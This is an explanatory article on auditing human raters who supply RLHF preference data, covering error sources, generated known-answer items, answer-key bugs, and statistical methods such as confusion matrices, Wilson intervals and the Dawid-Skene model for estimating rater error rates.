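# Auditing human feedback on AI with generated tasks whose answers are known

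## How human ratings train AI systems, and where errors enter

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge the systems' outputs, and then train the systems on those judgments. Most of these judgments have no answer key, such as which of two poems or two pieces of advice is better. An auditor can still test raters by mixing in known-answer items, which are tasks whose correct answers are already on file, such as those a computer program generated along with the answers. The errors such an audit can catch depend on what raters do and on what happens to their choices afterwards.

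A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text. Prediction alone does not make it answer questions well, so developers train it further. When a task has a checkable result, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, software can score the model's outputs. For much of the rest, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare outputs, a second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. RLHF uses comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

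### One comparison, from prompt to trained system

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, released a large set of such comparisons in 2022. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) discusses one of them. A user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks what other activities the system would recommend. The rater chose a reply that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

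Anthropic's raters recorded such choices on an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other. For training, the developers kept only which reply won, so the dataset holds a prompt, a "chosen" reply and a "rejected" reply, but not the rater's reasons or doubts. Some current projects ask raters for more. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes raters for OpenAI who read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies.

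The developer next trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the reward. A rule has to connect these numbers to the raters' choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two replies have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(a rater prefers reply 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and as the difference grows, the probability moves towards 0 or 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a half-trained reward model gives the reply with the new ideas a reward of 2 and the board-game reply a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference. The 0.73 is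 the predicted probability that raters will choose the reply with the new ideas, which can differ from the probability that this reply is better whenever raters err.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become more probable. Each choice pushes the chosen reply's reward up relative to the other's, and the strength of the push is one minus the probability that the reward model had given that choice. If the rater in the example had picked the reply with new ideas, the push would have been 0.27. The rater picked the board games, which had a probability of 0.27, so the push is 0.73 and in the wrong direction. One such label does little harm among thousands of correct ones. A mistake that many raters make in the same direction is worse, because more labels from the same raters reinforce it.

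In the last step, the language model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. Raters never see most of these replies, and the reward model stands in for their judgement. Training therefore reinforces high-scoring replies even where raters had rewarded the wrong thing. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert warns that strong optimisation amplifies these biases in the data.

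### Where errors enter

To see how common labels like the board-game one are, Yeh and colleagues compared the labels in Anthropic's dataset with the verdicts of eight other reward models, all near the top of a public ranking. For about 26% of the labels, at most three of the eight models agreed with the rater. This check relies on AI feedback, which has errors of its own, so low agreement is only a reason to suspect a label. The researchers then gave 160 of the comparisons to three new raters, who had to explain their answers. Where all eight models and most of the new raters rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to plain mistakes. Where the new raters disagreed among themselves, the researchers attributed only 2% to plain mistakes and nearly all the rest to differences in taste, in criteria or in how strictly people applied those criteria.

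A bad or doubtful label can thus have quite different origins:

- Inattention. A tired or hurried rater clicks without reading closely. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, put this into the Bradley-Terry model by multiplying the difference in reward by an effort level between 0 and 1. At an effort of one half, the 73% in the example above falls to 62%. At zero the rater is tossing a coin.
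- Misunderstanding. A rater can work carefully at the wrong task. One person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, a third actionable, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training are among the working conditions covered in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States.
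- Lack of skill. Someone without legal training may be unable to see which of two contract clauses is sound. Domain experts are often essential for such material, though James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, adds that experts also differ with one another.
- Style. Longer answers look more helpful, an effect that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as verbosity bias. Lambert adds the pull of a reply's opening words, of its formatting, and of agreement with what the user already believes.
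- Fraud. Some raters hand the work to a chatbot. Others collect the pay without doing the work, or do it badly on purpose. One person who had rated outputs for several AI companies told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, of choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output.
- Disagreement over values. Two attentive raters may weigh caution against frankness differently, and both may be right about what they value. This need not be error at all, though the dataset records it in the same way. (Some raters may have no settled preference until the question forces one out of them.)

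Some useless labels result from the design of the rating task, not from rater error. Yeh and colleagues found pairs in which both replies gave harmful advice, for example on cheating in exams. The original raters could not mark both as bad, so they had to choose one, and the dataset labels their choice as the more harmless reply.

### Why the labels resist checking

A company can check a sample of image labels because a photograph either shows a cat or it does not, but comparisons of text mostly lack a correct answer to check against. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that raters' choices are noisy. If its probability for a pair is 0.73, even a fully committed rater will choose the less popular reply about one time in four, so a single odd choice reveals almost nothing about the rater. Liu and colleagues note that it is also infeasible to trace the finished system's faults back to one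 rater, because the training data mix many human and AI sources. In practice, they say, this leaves an honour code or laborious checking by experts. An expert may well judge better than the rater, but the expert's judgment is also an opinion when the task is open-ended, meaning that no procedure gives the correct answer.

The common substitute is to give several raters the same item and count how often they agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five raters labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports reliability scores for the raters in MultiPref, an open preference dataset. The average was 0.646, and most raters scored between 0.5, roughly the level of guessing, and 0.8. The very low scores mostly belonged to raters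 with too few labels for a stable estimate. These scores come from a statistical fit to the preference data, not from checking labels against known answers.

Raw agreement can also mislead in the flattering direction. Imagine two raters who read nothing and each mark nine replies in ten as harmless, at random. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa, which James defines as

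κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement that chance alone would produce. For the two idle raters both are 0.82, and kappa is zero. The correction removes luck, however, and leaves shared bias untouched. Three raters who always pick the longer reply will agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and all three will be wrong every time the shorter reply is better. Time pressure may even raise agreement for the wrong reasons, James notes, because it pushes people towards superficial judgments.

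Measurement researchers distinguish reliability from validity. Ratings are reliable if the same rater gives the same answer next month, or if different raters give the same answer today. They are valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Agreement is evidence only of reliability. A rater who reads "helpful" as "informative" could repeat every answer a month later and still be measuring something other than what the company asked about. Low agreement does not prove bad work, because some items are ambiguous. To learn whether raters are accurate, an auditor needs to compare their answers with something that does not come from raters.

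### What is known about the organisation of rating work

AI companies buy much of this labour through intermediaries. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help improve models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys by October 2026. Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 documentation reproduced on the website ConductAtlas. Projects for OpenAI can involve more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document obtained by Cox.

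Lambert gives a rare description of buying labels from a vendor. A smaller contract costs around $500,000 and may run for six weeks, with labels delivered weekly. The buyer and vendor spend the early weeks settling the instructions, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the labels from those weeks for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the data improving the model, but this does not always happen.

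Cox reports, based on documents and interviews, that one group of raters reviews the work of another. The reviewers look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording or very fast completion. Under their instructions, they must judge the overall pattern and may not use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable. Mercor told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. These checks may deter cheating, but an honest rater with poor judgment can still pass them all.

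Outsiders can verify very little of this. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had published both its complete human preference data and its procedure for gathering them. Among recent releases, Nvidia's HelpSteer series has the largest collections of human preferences. Companies normally keep their instructions to raters private too. OpenAI published a set in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and later deleted it, though Lambert recovered a copy. Without the instructions and the labels, nobody outside a company can check whether its trained model reflects what it asked raters to reward. Independent researchers rely on a few open datasets, some of them old. The error rates in Anthropic's 2022 comparisons may be a poor guide to the work of a lawyer paid $400 an hour in 2026, and no public data show whether the lawyer's work is better.

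Tasks with known answers give an auditor an outside standard for checking raters, which agreement among raters does not provide, because the answers exist before any rater sees the task. The auditor must still establish what a rater's results on these tasks can measure, and whether those results hold when the same rater judges tasks with no recorded correct answer.

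## What a generated task with a known answer is

According to *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013), companies commonly use items whose correct answers they already know to measure the work of people who do small paid tasks online. The paper calls these items gold. Someone normally has to supply the answers, which takes time and money. With a generated item, a computer program produces the task and its answer together.

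A system of generated items has four parts:

- The generator is the program itself. It turns a random number (the seed) and some settings into a finished task. The same seed always gives the same task, so an auditor can rebuild any item that a rater disputes.
- The answer key holds the correct answers, which the generator records as it builds the tasks.
- The difficulty setting controls how much work it takes to find the answer.
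- The fresh supply comes from changing the seed. It matters because raters who keep meeting the same items can learn to recognise them.

Researchers built most current generators to train and test AI models, not to audit people, but the parts are the same. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators for subjects such as algebra, logic and common games. Some settings, such as the number of points in a graph, change the difficulty. Others change the problem's structure, or only its style, such as the names and number formats. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) describes 50 generators. Each takes a seed and a difficulty level and produces a prompt, a reference answer, a record of how the program built the task, and a function that scores answers.

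A generator can choose the answer first and build a task around it, or it can propose a task and then solve it. *ArgGYM* (2026), a collection of problems about arguments and counterarguments, uses the second method. One program proposes a problem and checks that it requires the intended kind of reasoning, and a separate logic engine computes the outcome. The system discards any problem that fails either step.

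### Other ways to get a known answer

The simplest known-answer item tells the rater what to choose. *Quality Control Features*, a manual page for Potato, a tool that collects human labels, includes a sample text that gives the correct answer and asks the rater to select it. Survey researchers widely use such items, which are called instructed attention checks. Liu and colleagues made some for AI feedback by adding a line to an ordinary comparison that told raters to select a particular reply, chosen at random. In one comparison, raters had to choose the safer reply to a user who wanted to make an ex-partner feel bad through social media, but the added line told them to choose the reply that explained how to do it. A rater who weighed safety carefully but skipped that line would fail, so these checks show whether someone read the instruction but little about their judgment.

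Expert-labelled items test a rater's judgment by comparing it with an expert's. One of Potato's examples is the sentence "The food was okay but nothing special", with neutral as the correct label. A rater could reasonably hear disappointment in it and mark it negative. Expert labels work best where the expert can support them with a fact, and each new label takes expert time.

Consensus items take less work to create, because they come from the raters' normal labelling. Potato can add an ordinary item to the answer key once, say, three raters have labelled it and all agree. The software doesn't count AI tools' labels towards this agreement, because tools that share a reference database also share its mistakes, which could then end up in the key. It also avoids grading raters on items that their own labels helped add. But people share mistakes too, so if the raters all favoured long replies,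 the key would reflect that preference.

Liu and colleagues let a reward model pick the items instead. For each comparison in the pool, the reward model scores both replies, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two rewards into p, the predicted probability that raters prefer reply 1. The certainty of the comparison is then

c = 2 × |p − 1/2|

which runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for complete confidence. The algorithm ranks all comparisons by certainty and takes the top n, with the reward model's favourite as the correct answer. The board-game comparison, with its invented p of 0.73, has a certainty of only 0.46. An equally invented reward difference of 5 gives a p of 0.993 and a certainty of 0.987, which might make the list. Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens of items, or up to a hundred, and having experts screen the candidates. The ranking should push down pairs with no clear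 winner, such as two competent replies about the history of the bed, which they give as an example.

To check that high certainty went with clear answers, researchers ran a reward model called Skywork on six preference datasets and compared the responses it scored highest with the recorded choices. On the most certain tenth of the comparisons, these matched more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. Agreement was lower on larger and less certain portions, and two other reward models showed a similar pattern.

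These percentages measure agreement with recorded choices, which may themselves be wrong. GPT-4 had rated the replies in UltraFeedback, one of the six "human preference" datasets, so there the check compared one AI model with another. The method is also circular, because the auditor grades raters with a model trained on raters' choices. If the earlier raters rewarded length, the reward model may be most confident about pairs in which one reply is much longer, and the audit will pass raters with the same habit. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to catch people clicking at random, because random clicks will disagree with the reward model whether or not it is biased. But items chosen this way are close to useless for finding mistakes that most raters share, unless the experts who screen the items catch the bias.

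### Programmatic gold

People used programs to make test items for raters before RLHF existed. *Programmatic Gold* (Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues, 2011) describes a method developed at CrowdFlower, a company that distributed small tasks to people online. The method starts with records known to be correct. Staff review earlier work by hand to decide which kinds of error are worth testing, and a program then introduces one of these errors into a correct record. For example, it might put the wrong city in a restaurant's entry. A rater checking that entry should reject it, and this answer is known because the program introduced the error.

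An altered entry still looks like real work because everything in it except the error comes from a real record. The auditor can also design the items to catch mistakes that raters make, such as checking a restaurant's name and ignoring its address. But the method works only if the alteration makes the record false. If the restaurant belongs to a chain with a branch in the second city, the altered entry may still be correct.

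In 2013, Abraham and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a different way to automate the work, using adaptive exploration, a family of methods that use the results so far to decide what to try next. Their evidence came from initial experiments in a simplified model.

### A generator for AI feedback

Raters of AI systems mostly compare replies, so a task generator for them has to produce a user's request, a correct reply and a flawed one. The generator below is an invented example.

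A user is organising five talks, in slots at 9:00, 10:00, 11:00, 13:00 and 14:00, and asks for a running order that meets four conditions:

- Ana's train arrives at 9:40, and the walk from the station takes 35 minutes.
- Ben has to speak before Dev.
- Chloe is free only in the afternoon.
- Ema's talk builds on Chloe's, so it has to come later.

The program makes the item in five steps:

1. It draws a random order, in this case Ben, Dev, Ana, Chloe, Ema.
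2. It writes conditions that this order satisfies.
3. It goes through all 120 possible orders and lists those that meet every condition. Here only the original order does.
4. It plants an error by swapping two speakers and counts the conditions that the new order breaks. There are ten possible swaps. Seven of them break exactly one condition and three break two, so the program chooses from the seven.
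5. It writes out both orders as replies, shuffles which one appears first, and records the correct one in the answer key.

The correct reply might be: "Ben can open at 9:00, with Dev at 10:00 and Ana at 11:00. After lunch, Chloe speaks at 13:00 and Ema at 14:00. This order works for everyone." The flawed reply uses the same sentences but puts Ana at 10:00 and Dev at 11:00. Ana cannot reach the venue before 10:15, so the claim that the order works for everyone is false.

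Both replies have the same length and sound equally confident, so a rater can't pass by always choosing the longer or more confident one. But because their wording is otherwise identical, a rater can find what to check just by looking for where the replies differ. A better version of the program would word the two replies differently, keep their lengths equal, and choose the wording of each without regard to which one is correct.

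The difficulty setting decides which error the program plants:

| Setting | Order in the flawed reply | What is wrong | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Ben, Dev, Chloe, Ana, Ema | Chloe speaks in the morning | Check one slot against one condition |
| Medium | Dev, Ben, Ana, Chloe, Ema | Dev speaks before Ben | Compare two slots |
| Hard | Ben, Ana, Dev, Chloe, Ema | Ana speaks before arriving | Add two times and compare the sum with a slot |

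More speakers and more conditions would add work at every setting. A new seed can also change the names and times, and replace the day of talks with a delivery round or a seating plan.

The auditor should ask raters the same question on generated tasks as on the target items, which are the real tasks whose answers the auditor lacks. If the question is which reply is more helpful, the answer key depends on the assumption that when two replies are otherwise alike, the one that does what the user asked is more helpful. Few people would dispute that. But if the flawed reply were also warmer or better explained, some people might reasonably prefer it, and the answer key would again be a matter of opinion.

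### When the key is wrong

A bug in a generator can put the same mistake into thousands of items. In a well-known case from AI testing, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used a generated river-crossing puzzle in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain rules. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the boat held three people however many pairs there were, and that no solution exists with three seats and more than five pairs. A boat with k seats can take at most 2k − 1 pairs across when k is at most 3, while a boat with four seats can take any number. The test therefore counted models as failing when they didn't solve larger puzzles that were impossible.

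In response, a later version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) concentrates on puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It adds that the main finding survives because most models' performance had already collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. This is a fair defence of the conclusion about the models, but the larger puzzles are still unsuitable as test items, because a rater asked to choose between two attempts at one of them would be choosing between two wrong answers. Step 3 of the scheduling generator guards against this, since an empty list of valid orders would show that the conditions cannot be met.

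Not every program can search all the possibilities, and some mistakes lie elsewhere, for example in how the program words the task or scores the answers. Sileo and colleagues audited two collections of generators, Reasoning Gym and SynLogic, and confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. One Reasoning Gym scorer gave full credit to any answer that was not blank. One SynLogic generator could show conditions that contradicted its stored solution. Sileo and colleagues advise against using the counts to rank the collections, because the audit was neither blind nor independent. They were comparing these collections with their own, which they had been correcting as they built it. The audit still shows that a program can produce a task and an answer together and get the answer wrong.

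An audit of more complicated software found a higher rate of defects. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined the programs that mark AI agents' work in several benchmarks, including Agents' Last Exam, which has a separate marking program for each task. An AI system read the code for 82 of these tasks and reported suspected defects, and a second AI system tried to refute each report. The researchers then ran counterexamples against the real marking programs wherever they could. They confirmed that the programs for 27 of the 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. The count rises to 62 if it includes tasks with defects that the second system failed to refute but no counterexample had confirmed.

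Most of the defects made the marking too lenient. In one data-processing task, an agent could assign every transaction to "unknown customer" and still get full marks, because the program compared only five totals. A program for a medical-style survival analysis passed work in which random numbers had replaced the survival times. Overly strict marking was rarer, though one program gave zero to standard commands for a computing cluster. These programs mark long and complicated work, so the figure of a third doesn't estimate the error rate in answer keys for raters. A program that checks four conditions on five talks has far fewer steps where an error could occur.

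Even a few wrong keys distort an audit. Suppose 5% of the keys in a set of two-way comparisons are wrong. A perfect rater then scores 95%, and a rater who is really right 90% of the time scores 86% (0.9 × 0.95 plus 0.1 × 0.05). A rater who guesses at random still scores 50%, so good raters look worse than they are and closer to random guessers.

Zhang and colleagues' method of testing marking programs can also be used to test answer keys. They start from a correct solution and make near-misses, for example by removing one step, and harmless variants. The program must reject the near-misses and accept the variants. For the talks, the auditor could give the program the correct order, a blank reply, each of the seven single-error orders, and the correct order with a remark about coffee added. Raters' answers provide a further check. If people who do well on everything else keep missing the same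 item, someone should look at its key before anyone loses pay over it.

### When the key is right but the item fails

Some tasks have more than one correct answer. The visual puzzle generators in *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) check for alternative solutions when a task is supposed to have only one, and otherwise keep every acceptable answer. *ReSyn* (2026) replaces the single reference answer with a program that tests any proposed answer. Comparing two replies does not require a unique running order, only that one reply meets all the conditions and the other does not.

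Ambiguous wording is harder to catch, because the checking program applies only one reading. Suppose the user had also asked that Ana and Chloe not speak back to back. In the correct reply, Ana speaks at 11:00 and Chloe at 13:00. A programmer who numbers the slots from 1 to 5 will treat these as adjacent, but many raters will say that lunch separates them. Both readings are defensible, and searching all 120 orders would not reveal the ambiguity. Sileo and colleagues found similar ambiguous edge cases in early versions of their own logic tasks. The auditor can reword the condition or drop the item, but should not mark either reading as a mistake.

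An item can also have a correct key but a planted error that no rater could find. If the request left out the length of Ana's walk, the program would still have her arrival time, 10:15, but the rater could not work it out. Careful and careless raters would both have to guess, so their scores would not distinguish them. An error that takes two hours to find has much the same effect when the rater has only five minutes.

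The difficulty setting alone does not show how hard an item will be for raters. The 15 levels in *ArgGYM* represent increasing "structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty", so a higher level has more parts but is not necessarily harder by a known amount. Results from AI models are also a poor guide, because people and models find different things hard. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes generated tasks that were meant to be easy, if tedious, for people, but that the leading models of the time failed once the settings were high enough. An auditor therefore has to try each setting on people who are known to be working carefully and have the usual amount of time. If nearly all of them find the error, missing it suggests carelessness. If only specialists find it, the item may still be a good test of skill, but it should not be used to accuse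 anyone of not trying.

The last problem is that a pair of replies may look nothing like the rest of the work, as when a scheduling puzzle appears in a batch of questions about relationships and poetry. Liu and colleagues argue that known-answer items should have the same format as the other items and come from the same distribution, since otherwise a rater can save their effort for the tests. Even a rater who suspects nothing may switch from forming an overall impression to checking a puzzle line by line. The answer key is still correct, but the score then measures how the person handles puzzles.

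An auditor can make tasks more like real work by using CrowdFlower's approach to alter a real reply. For instance, a program can change the total in a reply that adds up the costs of a trip. But the auditor then has to check that the original reply was correct, because an unnoticed mistake elsewhere in it could leave the rater comparing two flawed replies. More realistic items require more of this checking by hand.

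## Estimating a rater's error rates

Suppose an auditor has mixed 40 generated items into a rater's work. Each item shows one running order for the day of talks, and the rater has to say whether it breaks any of the user's conditions. Half of the orders contain a planted error and half are sound. The rater gets 34 right, or 85%. This example and those below are invented unless a source is named.

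The auditor sorts the answers into a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true answer and a column for each answer the rater can give:

| | Rater says "flawed" | Rater says "sound" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order is flawed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Order is sound | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the rater marks positive. Here, "positive" means flawed, so sensitivity is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that the rater marks negative, in this case 19 out of 20, or 95%. The overall score of 85% doesn't show that the rater misses one in four flawed items but wrongly flags only one in 20 sound ones.

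The overall score also depends on the mix of items. If only four of the 40 orders were flawed, someone who called everything sound without reading would score 90%. Youden's J avoids this problem:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The rater in the table has a J of 0.75 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.70. The person who calls everything sound has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so their J is 0. A perfect rater has a J of 1. J can be negative, for instance if someone confuses the two buttons. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that a person who always gives the wrong answer provides as much information as one who is always right, because the auditor can reverse the answers.

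The same table works for comparisons of two replies, where the true answers are "the first reply is better" and "the second reply is better". A gap between the two rows shows that a rater favours whichever reply comes first.

### How much 40 items can show

Another 40 items might have given this rater 80% or 90%. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval, and one that works well for small samples is the Wilson interval, which Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2013), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, use in estimating raters' error rates:

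( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.85 and n = 40, the formula gives 0.82 ± 0.11, or about 71% to 93%. Intervals made this way contain the rater's true accuracy about 95% of the time.

The separate rates are less certain because each depends on only 20 items. The interval for sensitivity, the share of errors this rater catches, runs from 53% to 89%. Joglekar and colleagues warn against dismissing people on so little evidence. They compare a rater who got one task wrong out of three with another who got ten wrong out of thirty. Both have an estimated error rate of one third, but the Wilson interval is 6% to 79% for the first rater and 19% to 51% for the second. Estimating an accuracy of 85% to within five percentage points takes about 200 items.

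The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If a generator always plants the same kind of error, forty of its items are closer to one question asked forty times, so the interval is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty about the rater's work as a whole.

An auditor with many raters can get more out of few items by pooling. Suppose the results of a large group show that accuracy averages 80% and varies moderately from person to person. The auditor can describe this spread with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with parameters 16 and 4 has the right average, and it has the same effect as giving every rater 20 imaginary items with 16 correct answers before the audit starts. The combined estimate for the rater above is then

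(34 + 16) / (40 + 20) = 50/60, or 83%

with a 95% interval of about 73% to 92%. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial model. It changes little for someone with 40 answers but a lot for a newcomer who has answered four items and got them all right. The raw score of 100% becomes (4 + 16) / (4 + 20), which is also 83%, with a wider interval of 66% to 95%.

Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average but less accurate for unusual raters. A new rater who is excellent or terrible will look ordinary until they have answered enough tasks. The pooled raters also need to be comparable, because grouping a lawyer with general raters would pull the lawyer's score on contract questions towards the wrong average.

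### Estimating error rates from overlapping answers

Raters label far more target items than known-answer items, and several raters often label the same target item. Comparing their labels gives some information about who makes mistakes, even without an answer key.

Joglekar and colleagues show this for three raters answering yes-or-no questions. If raters 1 and 2 have error rates e₁ and e₂ and make their mistakes independently, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

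agreement = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown error rates. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the items, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. If each rater is right more often than wrong, the only solution is error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% for raters 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

The standard general method is older. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where different doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. It estimates a full confusion matrix for every rater and a probable answer for every item, and it can handle more than two possible answers. The calculation goes as follows:

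1. Guess the true answers from the votes. If two of three raters call a reply flawed, treat it as two-thirds flawed.
2. Fill in each rater's confusion matrix as if these guesses were the answer key. The reply in step 1 adds two thirds of an item to the "flawed" row and one third to the "sound" row. Also work out what share of all the items is flawed.
3. Use these matrices and this share to recalculate the probability that each item is flawed.
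4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example of step 3, which translates into flawed replies like this. One reply in five is flawed. Rater A flags 75% of flawed replies but also 40% of sound ones. Rater B flags 65% and 30%, and rater C flags 90% and 20%. A and B call a certain reply flawed, while C calls it sound. For each possible truth, the method multiplies its starting probability by the probability of each rater's answer:

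- Flawed: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- Sound: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the reply is flawed is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%. C's answer outweighs A's and B's because A and B often raise false alarms and C rarely misses a real error. A rater with a J of 0 would have no influence, since their answer is equally probable whether or not the reply is flawed.

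The method needs a fair number of answers from each person. With few answers or many answer options, it fits the confusion matrices to noise, as Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*. One remedy is again pooling, here by grouping raters with similar confusion matrices. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) notes that a simple majority vote is very competitive when projects collect five or more labels per item from raters they have already screened, as they commonly do. Across its datasets, methods based on confusion matrices had lower average accuracy than majority voting. That comparison is about finding the right answers to the items, however, and a majority vote does not by itself estimate anyone's error rates.

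### When raters share a mistake

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that raters make mistakes independently of one another once the true answer is fixed. Suppose the longer reply is the worse one in 20% of comparisons, and three raters choose it every time. On the other comparisons, each rater errs independently 5% of the time. Each rater's true error rate is 24%, but each pair of raters agrees on 92.4% of the items. The three equations above would then estimate an error rate of about 4%.

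Human raters' errors are often dependent in this way. In three datasets, covering photo comparisons, questions about images and coursework grading, Joglekar and colleagues found that raters' errors were positively correlated because everyone made more mistakes on the hard tasks. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which raters marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones.

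AI judges also make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models supplied about as much independent evidence as two. On 51 items, all nine models were wrong. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that methods that assume independence can pick the wrong answer even when they use the correct error rates for every judge. When a hidden factor affects all the judges, adding more judges does not close the gap between these methods and the best possible one.

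A statistical model can underestimate the accuracy of a rater who doesn't share the other raters' mistakes. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five medical tests on 500 people. Four of the tests tended to miss the same infected patients. The fifth made its errors independently and had a specificity of 99%. A model that assumed all five tests made their errors independently underestimated the fifth test's specificity, and its 95% interval contained the true value in only 8% of the simulations. When four tests miss an infection and the fifth finds it, such a model tends to classify the patient as healthy and the fifth test's result as a false positive. Similarly, a rater who catches a persuasive error that four colleagues overlooked could be assigned too high an error rate.

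Known-answer items supply the missing outside information. To include them in the Dawid-Skene method, the auditor fixes each one's probability at 0 or 1 according to the answer key. Jin and colleagues describe earlier work that used known answers in this way to refine the method's estimates. If the auditor gives 50 known-answer items to the three raters who prefer longer replies, and the longer reply is the worse one as often as in the real work, each rater will get about 12 wrong, compared with the two expected from an error rate of 4%.

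Medical statisticians have studied how much such anchoring helps. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for diagnosing schistosomiasis, it is typically very difficult to tell from the results of ten or fewer tests which form of dependence is present. But *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, reports that Paul Albert and Lori Dodd found the error estimates hardly depend on which form the statistician assumes if a definitive test establishes the truth for even a small percentage of patients.

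In the medical case, the patients with a definitive result come from the population under study, but generated items are not a sample of the real rating work. They expose a mistake that raters share only if raters have the chance to make it on them. In the scheduling generator, both replies have the same length, so raters who favour long replies would do well on its items, and the anchor would appear to confirm the false 4%.

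### How many known-answer items to use

Every known-answer item takes up time that the rater could have spent on a target item. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for tasks in which people estimate a quantity, such as a price. In their simplest model, each answer is the true value plus the rater's personal bias plus random noise. The auditor estimates a rater's bias from the known-answer items, subtracts it from the rater's other answers, and averages the corrected answers to each target item. The expected squared error of that average is

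(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, r is the number of raters per target item, and k is the number of known-answer items per rater. A larger k gives a better estimate of the bias and makes the second factor smaller. But if each rater can answer only ℓ items in total, it leaves ℓ − k for the target items, so r falls. The error is smallest when k is roughly the square root of ℓ. Someone who answers 100 items should therefore get about ten with known answers. If raters also differ in how noisy they are, the rule becomes roughly the square root of 3ℓ, or about 17.

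An auditor needs fewer known answers if the auditor also uses raters' answers to target items to estimate their error rates, as in the Dawid-Skene method. The rule is then ℓ divided by the square root of the number of target items. With 100 items per rater and 2,500 target items, this gives two items with known answers per rater.

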